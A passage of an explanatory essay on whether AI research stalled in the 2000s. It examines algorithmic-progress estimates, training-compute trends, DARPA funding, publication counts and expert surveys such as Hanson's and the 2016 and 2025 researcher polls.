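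- *Chess.* On one long-running list, the best program gained about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Several lists then show a large jump in 2008, when a new version of the program Rybka appeared, and no clear progress from then until 2013.
- *Go.* Programs improved by about one handicap stone a year over three decades, but the early part of that trend relies on guesswork, because few programs played enough people to earn a rating.
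- *Machine learning.* Gains in percentage accuracy had become much smaller, except in some vision tasks, though as with the speech results this partly reflects the scale.

None of these records shows a general halt after 2003. Linear programming and chess had flat stretches, but these began at different times, and at least one followed a large jump. Grace cautions that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others.

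### Language models

For neural networks, researchers usually replace hardware in this calculation with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. They then measure algorithmic progress as the fall in training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The training compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

Language models are harder to compare because they quickly reach the top of each benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. It assumes that a model scores about 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and that the score approaches 0 or 100 percent as the gap between them widens. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models and tests that link them.

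The group then estimated algorithmic progress with the formula C = k × ln F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the training method. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Some developers train several sizes of model with the same method. Within three such families, all from the LLaMA series, differences in compute gave an average k of 0.168.
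2. With k fixed, the formula gives b for every other model. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year.
3. To raise capability by 0.297 with compute alone, a developer would have to increase ln F by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. That means multiplying compute by e^1.77, about 6.

Ho and colleagues therefore estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but the uncertainty is very large. The estimated factor is 5 for the oldest LLaMA family, 4 for the second and 20 for the newest, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute for small and large models, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

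Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it with something closer to a time leap experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with old and new methods and compared the compute each needed to predict text equally well. The old model was an LSTM, a type of neural network common before 2017. The new one was a transformer, the design behind modern language models, with later improvements included.

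At a modest level of accuracy, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Multiplying the gains from each separate change gives a factor of 21.7, so the gains overlapped, as they often did in document search. At a stricter level of accuracy, which takes more compute, the advantage rose to 29 times. Most changes made since 2017 helped small and large models about equally, but the switch from LSTM to transformer helped more as compute increased.

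An earlier study, also led by Anson Ho, had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. When they extended their curves to the compute budgets of 2023, the gain grew to 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help more at large scale. The experiments used networks with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, so the 3,360-fold estimate depends on a very long extrapolation. Better settings for the LSTM, which few people have tried to train at scale, might also narrow the gap between it and the transformer.

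If this is right, much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from spending more on compute, and the measured rate of progress again depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train ever larger transformers with a technique that always halves the compute they need. The gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so there is no progress from year to year. Yet the same models appear to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from rare changes of design, as it had in Go, with long periods of small refinements in between.

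*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) asks whether AI that improves its own software could set off runaway progress without more hardware. Davidson accepts that gains depend on scale but expects this to distort estimates only slightly in practice. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare a new method with one only a few months old, which leaves little time for compute to grow between the two. If so, scale dependence would mostly distort estimates that span a decade. The essay asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

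Companies have begun to publish a little data. In December 2026, Kaplan released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before a second stage of training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. This kind of measure, which Gundlach's group also used, doesn't capture whatever the second stage adds. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, but o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A chart of loss alone could therefore show a plateau while the finished models were still improving.

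Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. In a calculation like the one by Ho and colleagues, overestimating compute makes a model's training method look worse than it is. If outsiders overestimated compute most for the newest models, they would also underestimate the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Laboratories usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, so outside researchers cannot yet tell how large that error is.

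## Records of papers, funding and computing power

Counts of papers, funding and computing power provide a check on Minsky's 2010 remark that basic research was dying out. Most suggest that AI research grew through the 2000s. The clearest exception is DARPA's funding for university computer scientists, which fell, though most of the lost money had paid for things other than AI.

### Papers and people

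AI Index (2017), a statistical project at Stanford University, counted the computer science papers tagged "Artificial Intelligence" in Scopus, a large database of academic publications. The yearly number had grown more than ninefold since 1996, an average of about 12 percent a year. Computer science papers as a whole had grown sixfold, so AI's share of them rose by about half. By 2016 the yearly number of AI papers was approaching 20,000, according to the World Economic Forum's *These charts will change how you see the rise of artificial intelligence* (2017).

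AI Index also compared papers, students and investment from 2000 onwards. It describes steady academic growth from the start, with investors taking notice only around 2010. This is evidence against a slump in publishing after 2003, which growth over the full twenty years would not rule out by itself.

A keyword count depends on what researchers call their work. After two AI winters, "AI" was an awkward name to put on a grant proposal, and many researchers preferred "machine learning" or "computer vision". Unsolved problems could therefore lose the name, as well as the solved ones Pollack described. Suppose researchers wrote 1,000 AI papers in 2000, 60 percent of them using the term, and 2,000 in 2010, only 25 percent of them using it. A search for the term would find 600 papers in 2000 and 500 in 2010, even though the field had doubled. If 75 percent of 4,000 papers used the term in 2016,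 the search would find 3,000, six times as many as in 2010, although the field had only doubled again. The Scopus count may therefore understate growth in the 2000s and overstate it afterwards.

Something similar happened on arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers, often before publication, and choose the subject labels themselves. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) analysed its contents up to August 2020. Topics typical of the label "neural and evolutionary computing" lost ground in the 2010s, while neural networks were taking over the field. Anyone following only that label would have concluded that neural networks were in decline. Klinger and colleagues suggest that much of the new work on neural networks came from people in vision and language, whose topics grew quickly.

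To avoid this trap, Klinger and colleagues started from four labels closely tied to AI, identified the terms unusually common in those papers, and then looked for papers under other labels that used the same terms heavily. Their database, however, is weak on early papers. Of the AI papers they found, 94 percent dated from after 2012 and 60 percent from after 2018. Scopus lists a couple of thousand AI papers for 1996, so the near absence of early papers probably reflects when AI researchers began posting on the site. In the mid-2000s, just 15 companies contributed to almost 60 percent of the AI papers there, another sign that the early sample is small and odd.

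A third approach is to count by conference. Audibert et al. (2022) followed three major AI conferences, the oldest of which began in 1969, together with the leading conferences on language, vision, machine learning and document search. This approach includes researchers who never called their work AI, but someone still has to decide which conferences to include.

Attendance records offer little evidence about the period in dispute. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* reports a total of 27,396 people at six large conferences in 2018, after average growth of 21 percent a year since 2011. That growth rate implies that about 7,000 people attended in 2011. Records for earlier years are patchy. AI Index found that attendance had moved from meetings on symbolic reasoning to those on machine learning, though a smaller community kept working on symbolic methods. A researcher who went only to the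 symbolic meetings could easily have thought that AI was fading.

### DARPA's money

American university researchers had a better reason to feel that support was shrinking. In April 2005 the *New York Times* reported that DARPA was sharply cutting its spending on open-ended computer science at universities. *Must Read* (2005), a commentary by the Computing Research Association, quotes the Berkeley computer scientist David Patterson as saying he was "worried and depressed". The House Committee on Science held a hearing on the matter in May, and the hearing record, *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), includes DARPA's own figures.

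| DARPA spending, in millions of dollars | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 546 | 583 |
| Computer science at universities | 214 | 123 |
| Universities: supercomputing | 67 | 14 |
| Universities: intelligent software | 28 | 8 |
| Universities: computer security | 20 | 4 |
| Universities: predicting terrorist threats | 11 to 12 | Cancelled by Congress |

Annual funding for universities fell by $91 million, or 43 percent, while total funding rose slightly. IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* gives $207 million for 2002, so nearly all of the fall came in the next two years. More than half of the fall was in supercomputing, where DARPA had moved from research to paying manufacturers to build machines. Funding for intelligent software, the item closest to AI, fell by $20 million. The four listed cuts add up to about $100 million, so universities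 must have gained roughly $10 million in other parts of computer science.

DARPA said it cut funding for intelligent software because the research had matured and was now going into military applications. Computer scientists answered that there was plenty of basic research left to do in new areas. Anthony Tether, DARPA's director, told the committee that the critics never said which research was not being done.

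The figures are less precise than they appear. DARPA did not budget by discipline, so its staff went through more than 400 projects and decided which ones counted as computer science. They had no university figures from before 2001. They also left out money that reached universities through other contractors, which in 2003 came to $75 million across all subjects.

Two months after Wired News reported Minsky's "brain-dead" remark, DARPA (2003) announced contracts for software assistants that would learn from the people they worked for. SRI International, a research institute in California, received $22 million for the first phase and Carnegie Mellon $7 million. According to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*, the full programme lasted five years, cost $150 million and involved more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. SRI's *Siri* calls it the largest known AI project in American history,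 though SRI was the main contractor and has an interest in saying so. The programme cost about $30 million a year, slightly more than universities had received for intelligent software in 2001, but companies such as Boeing shared the money.

The programme's aims weaken Minsky's claim, because they were close to what he said researchers had given up on. DARPA wanted systems that could reason, reflect on their experience and respond well to surprises. MIT was one of SRI's subcontractors. MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007) reported that work was still going on at 25 universities and companies. The programme's best-known product was Siri, which Apple put on the iPhone in 2011. Siri is well short of a thinking machine, but a large and well-funded group had been trying to build something more general than a voice assistant.

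Researchers who lost DARPA money turned to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder. Its computing directorate received 2,000 proposals in 1999 and 6,500 in 2004. Its budget grew, but the success rate fell to 16 percent, the lowest in the foundation. Some of the competition came from growth in the field, as the 24 leading American computer science departments added nearly 300 faculty members in four years, an increase of 27 percent. A professor whose proposals kept being rejected could reasonably feel that research was dying out, when in fact more people were competing for the money.

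All of this concerns only the United States. AI Index (2018) found that 83 percent of AI papers in 2017 came from outside the country, so even a severe cut in American funding would not have stopped the field.

### Complaints in the press

If AI had visibly stalled in the 2000s, journalists might have written about it. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found about 8,000. Three online workers read each paragraph, rated its relevance and optimism, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. One of the fears was "lack of progress", meaning that AI was advancing more slowly than people had expected.

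The share of AI articles making this complaint peaked in 1988, at the start of the second AI winter, and then declined. It rose a little shortly before 2016, but many of those later articles looked back at earlier disappointments. Minsky, Kassan and Fortner therefore made their complaints during a long period when such coverage was declining. AI's share of all *Times* articles was lowest in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years.

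The method has weaknesses. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear even if only one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Such errors matter less for a trend, provided they were about as common in every year. The search terms are a bigger problem, because they would miss an article about a disappointing speech recogniser that never mentioned AI. Newspaper readers can also be impressed by products while researchers are stuck.

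### Computing power

Developers of older systems rarely reported their training compute, so later researchers had to reconstruct it. In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first published in 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez explain two ways of doing this. AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, is one of their examples:

1. *Counting operations.* AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, to process one picture. Doubling this counts both halves of each pair, and tripling the result allows for the work of adjusting the network. With 1.2 million pictures and 90 passes through the collection, the total is 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90, or about 4.9 × 10^17 operations.
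2. *Timing the hardware.* Training took between five and six days on two graphics processors, each capable of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. Amodei and Hernandez assume that such chips achieve about a third of their maximum. Over five and a half days (475,200 seconds), that gives 2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 475,200 × 0.33, or about 5.0 × 10^17 operations.

The two answers agree very well. For systems from before 2012, OpenAI's researchers aimed only to be right within a factor of ten.

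Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected such estimates for 123 milestone systems and fitted trend lines to them. The line for 1952 to 2010 rises from 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 operations, an increase of about 6.7 billion times. That is 32.6 doublings in 696 months, or one every 21.3 months. The line for 2010 to 2022 rises from 10^15 to 6 × 10^22, which is 25.8 doublings in 144 months, or one every 5.6 months.

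| Who made the estimate | Period | Time for training compute to double |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1959 to 2012 | About 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months |
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010 to 2022 | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models only | Late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months |

OpenAI's estimated doubling time of 3.4 months is much shorter than later estimates. Sevilla and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: from late 2015, a few companies trained models with about a hundred times as much compute as everyone else. A line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program of 2017, runs from the ordinary group to the very large one, so it is steeper than the trend within either. Alex Lyzhov instead measured growth from AlphaGo Zero onward. He concluded that it had stalled, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020,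 had used only 1.5 times as much compute. The choice of end points therefore made growth look very fast before AlphaGo Zero and nearly flat after it. Sevilla and colleagues admit that they are not confident about dividing the models into two groups.

Neither study found a slump in the 2000s. OpenAI concluded that AI winters and periods of excitement had little effect on how much compute researchers used. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the early trend from Sevilla and colleagues rests on 19 systems in 58 years, or about one every three years, so a five-year pause could easily go unnoticed.

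Outsiders have to guess more about recent models. To estimate what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.5, Epoch AI, a research group, assumed that the company used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips. The last two trends in the table, if continued from the start of 2022 to mid-2026, would have reached 3 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations is consistent with that, but an upper limit doesn't show that the growth continued.

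The total supply of computing power has kept growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that capacity had increased 2.6 times in a year, doubling about every nine months. OpenAI's capacity tripled during 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts of electrical power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. But companies also use their chips to run experiments and serve customers, so the totals do not show how much computing power went into any one model.

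### Waiting for hardware, or for ideas

The change of pace around 2010 suggests that researchers in the lean years already had the right methods and were waiting for data and faster computers. Klinger and colleagues point out that many key concepts of deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s. They cite Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds partly because suitable hardware happens to exist. Deep learning succeeded when graphics processors, built for video games, turned out to suit it. They also quote an account of AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum's view that backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's connections, was for decades "cool math that didn't really accomplish anything".

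Hardware did matter, but it is misleading to say that the field was "waiting" for it. On the trend for 1952 to 2010, a typical milestone system would not have used as much compute as AlexNet until about 2030 (or about 2024 if the line is fitted up to 2011). AlexNet used that much in 2012 with two gaming cards and less than a week of computing, so the budget was within reach. Few researchers had thought it worthwhile to train a network that way. OpenAI attributes the later growth in compute mainly to researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, so much of that growth was a result of success.

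Some of the decisive ideas were also new and took little compute to test. OpenAI lists several. Word2Vec, a 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers, needed less than a tenth of AlexNet's compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used about 15 times as much as AlexNet, but only about one twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used in the same year. More compute in 2005 would not have produced these ideas or Monte Carlo tree search.

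The hardware explanation therefore works best for object recognition and the sound models in speech recognition, where an old method improved dramatically once it had enough data and computing power. It works less well for Go and language, which also needed new designs. Even there, the effects of design and hardware are hard to separate. The transformer's advantage over older networks grows with computing power, so a small experiment in 2005 might have shown only a modest improvement.

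### More papers, but not more variety

Paper counts also don't show how different the papers are from one another. Klinger and colleagues used a program to sort the words in AI abstracts into topics, then measured the field's diversity in several ways. One measure depends on how evenly papers are spread across topics and how different the topics are. If a field divides its papers equally between two unrelated topics, two papers picked at random have a 50 percent chance of being on different topics. With a 90–10 split, the chance is 18 percent.

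By this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 but stopped growing in 2017, even though the number of papers continued to grow rapidly. Other topic models and ways of selecting papers gave broadly similar results, and in some cases showed a decline. Research involving companies was consistently less diverse than the rest and concentrated on deep learning. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, also had some of the least diverse research, though the estimates for single institutions are very uncertain.

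Klinger and colleagues worry about lock-in. Once one method leads, each researcher does best by working on it, and companies build hardware and software to suit it, which makes the alternatives look even worse. If the leading method then runs into a limit, few people will have kept working on the alternatives. Convolutional networks were such an alternative before 2012, and a minority of researchers had kept working on them.

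The argument partly resembles Minsky's complaint that most researchers each followed a single method. But the data fit his timing badly, since diversity was rising in the years just after he made the complaint. The data also end in 2020. A field may concentrate on one method because it works better than the others, and a measure of variety cannot distinguish this from premature lock-in.

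## Asking researchers how far their field has come

Researchers who have spent decades on one problem can notice things that paper counts and test scores don't measure. Several surveys have therefore collected researchers' own judgments, usually about how far the field is from human-level AI, the goal that Minsky accused it of giving up. Those who looked back over the 1990s and 2000s mostly described slow progress, and none described a halt.

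### The 2006 poll at Dartmouth

In July 2006 researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 conference. One of seven poll questions asked participants when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent chose "never", which leaves 18 percent for anything sooner.

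These figures are second-hand because the web page with the results is no longer accessible, and AI Impacts could not find out how many people voted. Luke Muehlhauser, who later looked into the poll, pointed out that many of the voters were probably college students and that some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. The question was also about the future, and someone who thought AI was advancing well could still answer "never", so the poll can't show whether people at the meeting thought the field had stalled.

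### Hanson's question

The economist Robin Hanson asked about the past instead. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he gave a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI. As he listened to the other talks, he wondered how far the field had come since his day. The demonstration that impressed him most was of a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7 percent of its sentences as true and 7.9 percent as describing something important in the video. Hanson thought this was good for such a hard problem.

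In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson guessed that research on probability in AI had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level abilities in twenty years, and that progress had not noticeably sped up. Looking back over thirty years, he thought it had slowed down, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance. A few others at a conference he attended, who had twenty years' experience, roughly agreed. Hanson then put the same question to experts he met at talks and workshops, and added their answers to the post until 2017.

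| Subfield | Who answered, and when | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in AI | Hanson and a few others, 2012 | 5–10% | None |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | No answer listed |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | No answer listed |
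| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Past human level before the period began | No answer listed |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
| Early stages of human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slower |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower |
| No particular subfield | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | No answer listed |
| Analysis of very large data sets | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
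| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| Explanations that people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | No answer listed |

Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a list of conditions, as when making a timetable. SAT is one example. In the early 1990s, computers were already better than people at such problems. In a second answer, Kautz agreed with Faltings on this. Peter Norvig, a search expert at Google, agreed with Faltings and Cardie, and said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years.

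AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* says in its summary that only one person observed acceleration, but its table lists four. All four answered in 2014 or later, and the three who dated the change put its start between about 2011 and 2013. Those dates agree with the records from speech and image recognition. In 2012, everyone Hanson asked about the pace of progress said it had been steady over the previous twenty years.

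That is some evidence against a stall in the 2000s. A researcher who had seen good progress in the 1990s and none after 2003 would have reported a slowdown, and nobody on the list reported one before 2014. But the list has only about fifteen people, all people Hanson happened to meet, and Meese studied human vision rather than computer vision. The answers also support part of Minsky's complaint, since most respondents thought their subfields still had at least nine-tenths of the way to go.

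### From a fraction to a date

Hanson used the answers to forecast human-level AI. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years, it covers f/T each year, and the rest of the distance is 1 − f. At the same speed, the remaining time is therefore

years remaining = T(1 − f)/f

If a field has come 10 percent of the way in 20 years, the rest would take 20 × 0.9/0.1, or 180, more years at the same rate. The same calculation gives 380 years for 5 percent, 80 for Cardie's 20 percent and 1,980 for 1 percent. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress, and might be "a great many centuries" away.

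The formula magnifies small differences in judgment. An answer of 6 percent instead of 5 moves the date 67 years earlier, and an answer of 4 percent moves it 100 years later. Probably no one can measure twenty years of research progress that precisely.

Hanson preferred this to asking for a date because it gave what he called an outside view, meaning a forecast based on the record of similar cases rather than on a detailed idea of how events will unfold. Experts can describe the last twenty years from memory, but to name a date they have to imagine discoveries that nobody has made. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) cites some support from another subject, a long-term study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolations.

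He also wanted people to judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. Looking back, anyone can define an area that has made great progress, because successful topics grow into named fields. A survey of today's fields would contain too many successes and leave out problems that people had given up on.

### The larger survey of 2016

In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and three colleagues put Hanson's question to a much larger group. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Each received only some of the questions. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording, which defines three points: A is where the respondent's area was when they started working in it, B is where it is now, and C is where software would have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks the area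 studies. Respondents estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C their area had covered, and said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in it.

Sixty-seven percent said the second half had been faster, and 10 percent said the first. In Hanson's survey, four of the nine people with a recorded answer (44 percent) reported acceleration. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the straight-line formula to 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out people who said their area had already reached human level. The median wait, counted from 2020, was 36 years. The same calculation for Hanson's survey gave 372 years. This matches a 5 percent answer from 2012, which implies a wait of 380 years, eight of which had passed by 2020.

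The surveys differed partly in their respondents' experience. Hanson asked only people with about twenty years in a field, and he suggested that AI Impacts check whether this mattered.

| Time in the subfield | Respondents in 2016 | Median implied wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years |
| 20 years or more (also counted in the row above) | 8 | 142 years |

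The eight veterans' answers are closer to those of Hanson's group than they appear. For someone with exactly twenty years in a field, a wait of 142 years from 2020 means the field covered about 12 percent of the distance in those twenty years, just above the top of Hanson's typical range. The modest difference between 12 percent and 5 percent becomes a gap of more than two centuries in the estimated wait when the formula is applied.

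### Why experience mattered

AI Impacts suggests two explanations for the gap. Most of the progress may have been recent, or newcomers may overestimate its importance. The first could produce a large gap even if everyone judged progress correctly. Suppose a field covered 5 percent of the distance between 1996 and 2010 and another 10 percent between 2010 and 2016. A researcher who started in 1996 has seen 15 percent covered in 20 years, and at that rate the rest would take another 113 years. One who started in 2010 has seen 10 of the remaining 95 points covered in six years, which implies 51 more years. The estimates differ because the first researcher's average includes the slower years before 2010.

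A survey about the past cannot show which line makes the better forecast, because that depends on whether the recent pace lasts. The veterans themselves may not have expected progress to follow the slower line. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers directly when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and found that seniority did not predict the answers. They measured seniority from the start of a person's doctorate rather than from entry into a subfield, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that experience affected how researchers described the past more than what they expected of the future.

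The choice of fields probably mattered too. The 2016 group were machine learning researchers, whose methods had just succeeded in speech and vision. Hanson's list includes analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 group gave as their area.

The 67 percent who reported acceleration are weaker evidence about the 2000s than they might seem. The median respondent's career had lasted six years, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. Even someone with ten years' experience was comparing 2006–2011 with 2011–2016. Only the few respondents with much longer careers could say whether progress was slower after 2003 than before, and the question didn't ask for that comparison.

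### What is wrong with the straight line

No agreed scale exists for "a fraction of the way". Cardie said 20 percent for language in 2013, and Kautz said 10 percent three years later, although the field had surely not gone backwards. Faltings thought computers had passed people at constraint satisfaction long ago, while Rossi gave constraint reasoning 10 percent. These experts may have been thinking of different tasks, or using different scales for the same task.

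The speech results show how much the scale matters. Suppose a program's error rate falls from 100 to 50 percent in twenty years, and people make errors 1 percent of the time. The program has covered just over half the distance to human performance on an ordinary scale and needs about 20 more years, but on a logarithmic scale it has covered 15 percent and needs 113 more years. An expert who estimates what fraction of the distance a field has covered is using some such scale, probably without noticing.

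The straight-line extrapolation also leaves out the growth in resources that accompanied past progress. On the trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted for 1952 to 2010, training compute grew about 2,500-fold every twenty years. Experts who reported 5 percent in twenty years were therefore describing progress made while compute grew at that rate. If "current rates of progress" includes the same growth for another 380 years, compute would have to grow about 10^64-fold, which no physical computer could supply.

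Critics take this as proof that the estimate is absurd, and that progress must speed up as resources approach whatever human-level AI requires. The second conclusion also assumes that computing power will keep growing. If it stopped growing, progress might slow down instead, and even 380 years could be too short. The researchers in the 2016 survey thought that hardware mattered a great deal. Computing costs had fallen by a factor of 20 over the previous decade, and the median respondent thought that a fall by a factor of only 5 would have meant half as much progress. The median answer was also 50 percent less progress with half the advances in algorithms, but only 30 percent less with half the research effort.

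Compute began to grow faster around 2010, just before Hanson asked his question, so his typical respondent was describing a period that had already ended, at least for compute growth.

It is also unclear how to combine the estimates for different subfields. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. It could arrive later if every subfield has to reach that level, or earlier if a few are enough. All three assumptions treat progress in each subfield as separate, so they don't account for a single method that advances many subfields at once.

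### The 2012 estimates in 2026

Extending the researchers' estimates in a straight line also predicts where each field should be today. Mitchell's estimate of 5 percent in twenty years implies that analogical reasoning would be 8.5 percent of the way to human level in 2026. For language, Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20 percent implies 33 percent, while Kautz's later estimate implies only 15 percent.

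Language research has now covered much more than a third of the distance to human level. In 2014 Norvig thought deeper question answering still had far to go. Programs now translate between major languages, summarise long documents and answer detailed questions about them, often as well as a competent person or better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that benchmark scores in language and reasoning rose so quickly in 2025 that the tests could not keep up. It is still debatable whether a small gap to human level remains or has already closed.

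Analogy is harder to judge because there is less agreement about what counts. Mitchell is known for work on letter-string puzzles, such as "If 'abc' changes to 'abd', what should 'ijk' change to?" By about 2023, general language models could solve most of these puzzles, though nobody had built them for analogies. 8.5 percent is far too low, though these results do not prove that the models match people at every sort of analogy. The video program that impressed Hanson in 2012 can also be compared with current models. Ordinary commercial models now routinely describe videos, and one that got three sentences in four wrong would be useless.

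The pessimistic answers have held up better in robotics. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that nobody could yet build a robot or similar agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks (AAAI 2025). Even so, Dollar's answer implies that robotic grasping is still less than 2 percent of the way to human level, which is hard to believe because Dollar had already noticed acceleration in 2014.

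The forecasts for language and analogy have therefore failed, but the experts' estimates of past progress may still have been fair. A field can cover 5 percent of the distance to its goal in twenty years and most of the rest in the next twenty. Or perhaps the distance was shorter than the experts believed, so by 2012 they had covered a larger share of it than they knew. We can't tell from the survey answers which explanation is right, and probably both are partly true.

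### The association's survey of 2025

For the association's 2025 report, 24 experienced researchers wrote about 17 topics, and 475 people answered a survey of the community. About 67 percent of the respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Rossi, who had told Hanson that her field was slowing down, led the project as the association's president, and Kautz was on the panel.

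The best-known result is that 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason about as broadly as a person. That may not be 76 percent of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer. Only about 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied systems. People who answered the AGI questions may have had stronger opinions about AGI than those who skipped them.

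The question was only about reaching one goal by scaling up, which means using the same methods with more computing power and data. Respondents could answer "very unlikely" whether they expected rapid progress from new methods or expected progress to stop. Of the four claims people make when they say AI has stalled, the question relates to the forecast that existing methods can go no further. Respondents were not asked whether progress had slowed.

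Headlines gave a much broader impression. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End* reported the wording correctly below the headline. Gizmodo wrote that the field was pursuing general intelligence the wrong way. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed the question by replacing "current AI approaches" with large language models. It then broadened the result by saying that most respondents believed technology companies had reached a dead end. It later said that progress in AI was not dead and pointed to reasoning models, which spend more time and computing power on each question. Fortune (2025) kept the original wording but presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, who had said that scaling up language models alone would not lead to human-level AI.

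The makeup of the group matters here, as it did in 2016. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 percent thought that symbolic techniques would have to supply at least half of what human-level reasoning needs. That is a high figure for a field that neural networks had dominated for a decade, so many respondents probably came from the older traditions or at least sympathised with them. They may have been right to doubt that scale was enough, but people who work on alternatives to the leading method, as Minsky did, have a motive to doubt it.

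It is also hard to say what would prove the 76 percent wrong. Reasoning models were spreading while the association prepared its report, and some respondents may have counted them as a current approach and others as something new. If a later system reaches general intelligence with larger networks and a different kind of training, both sides could reasonably claim to have predicted it.

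## Later announcements of a plateau, 2018 to 2026

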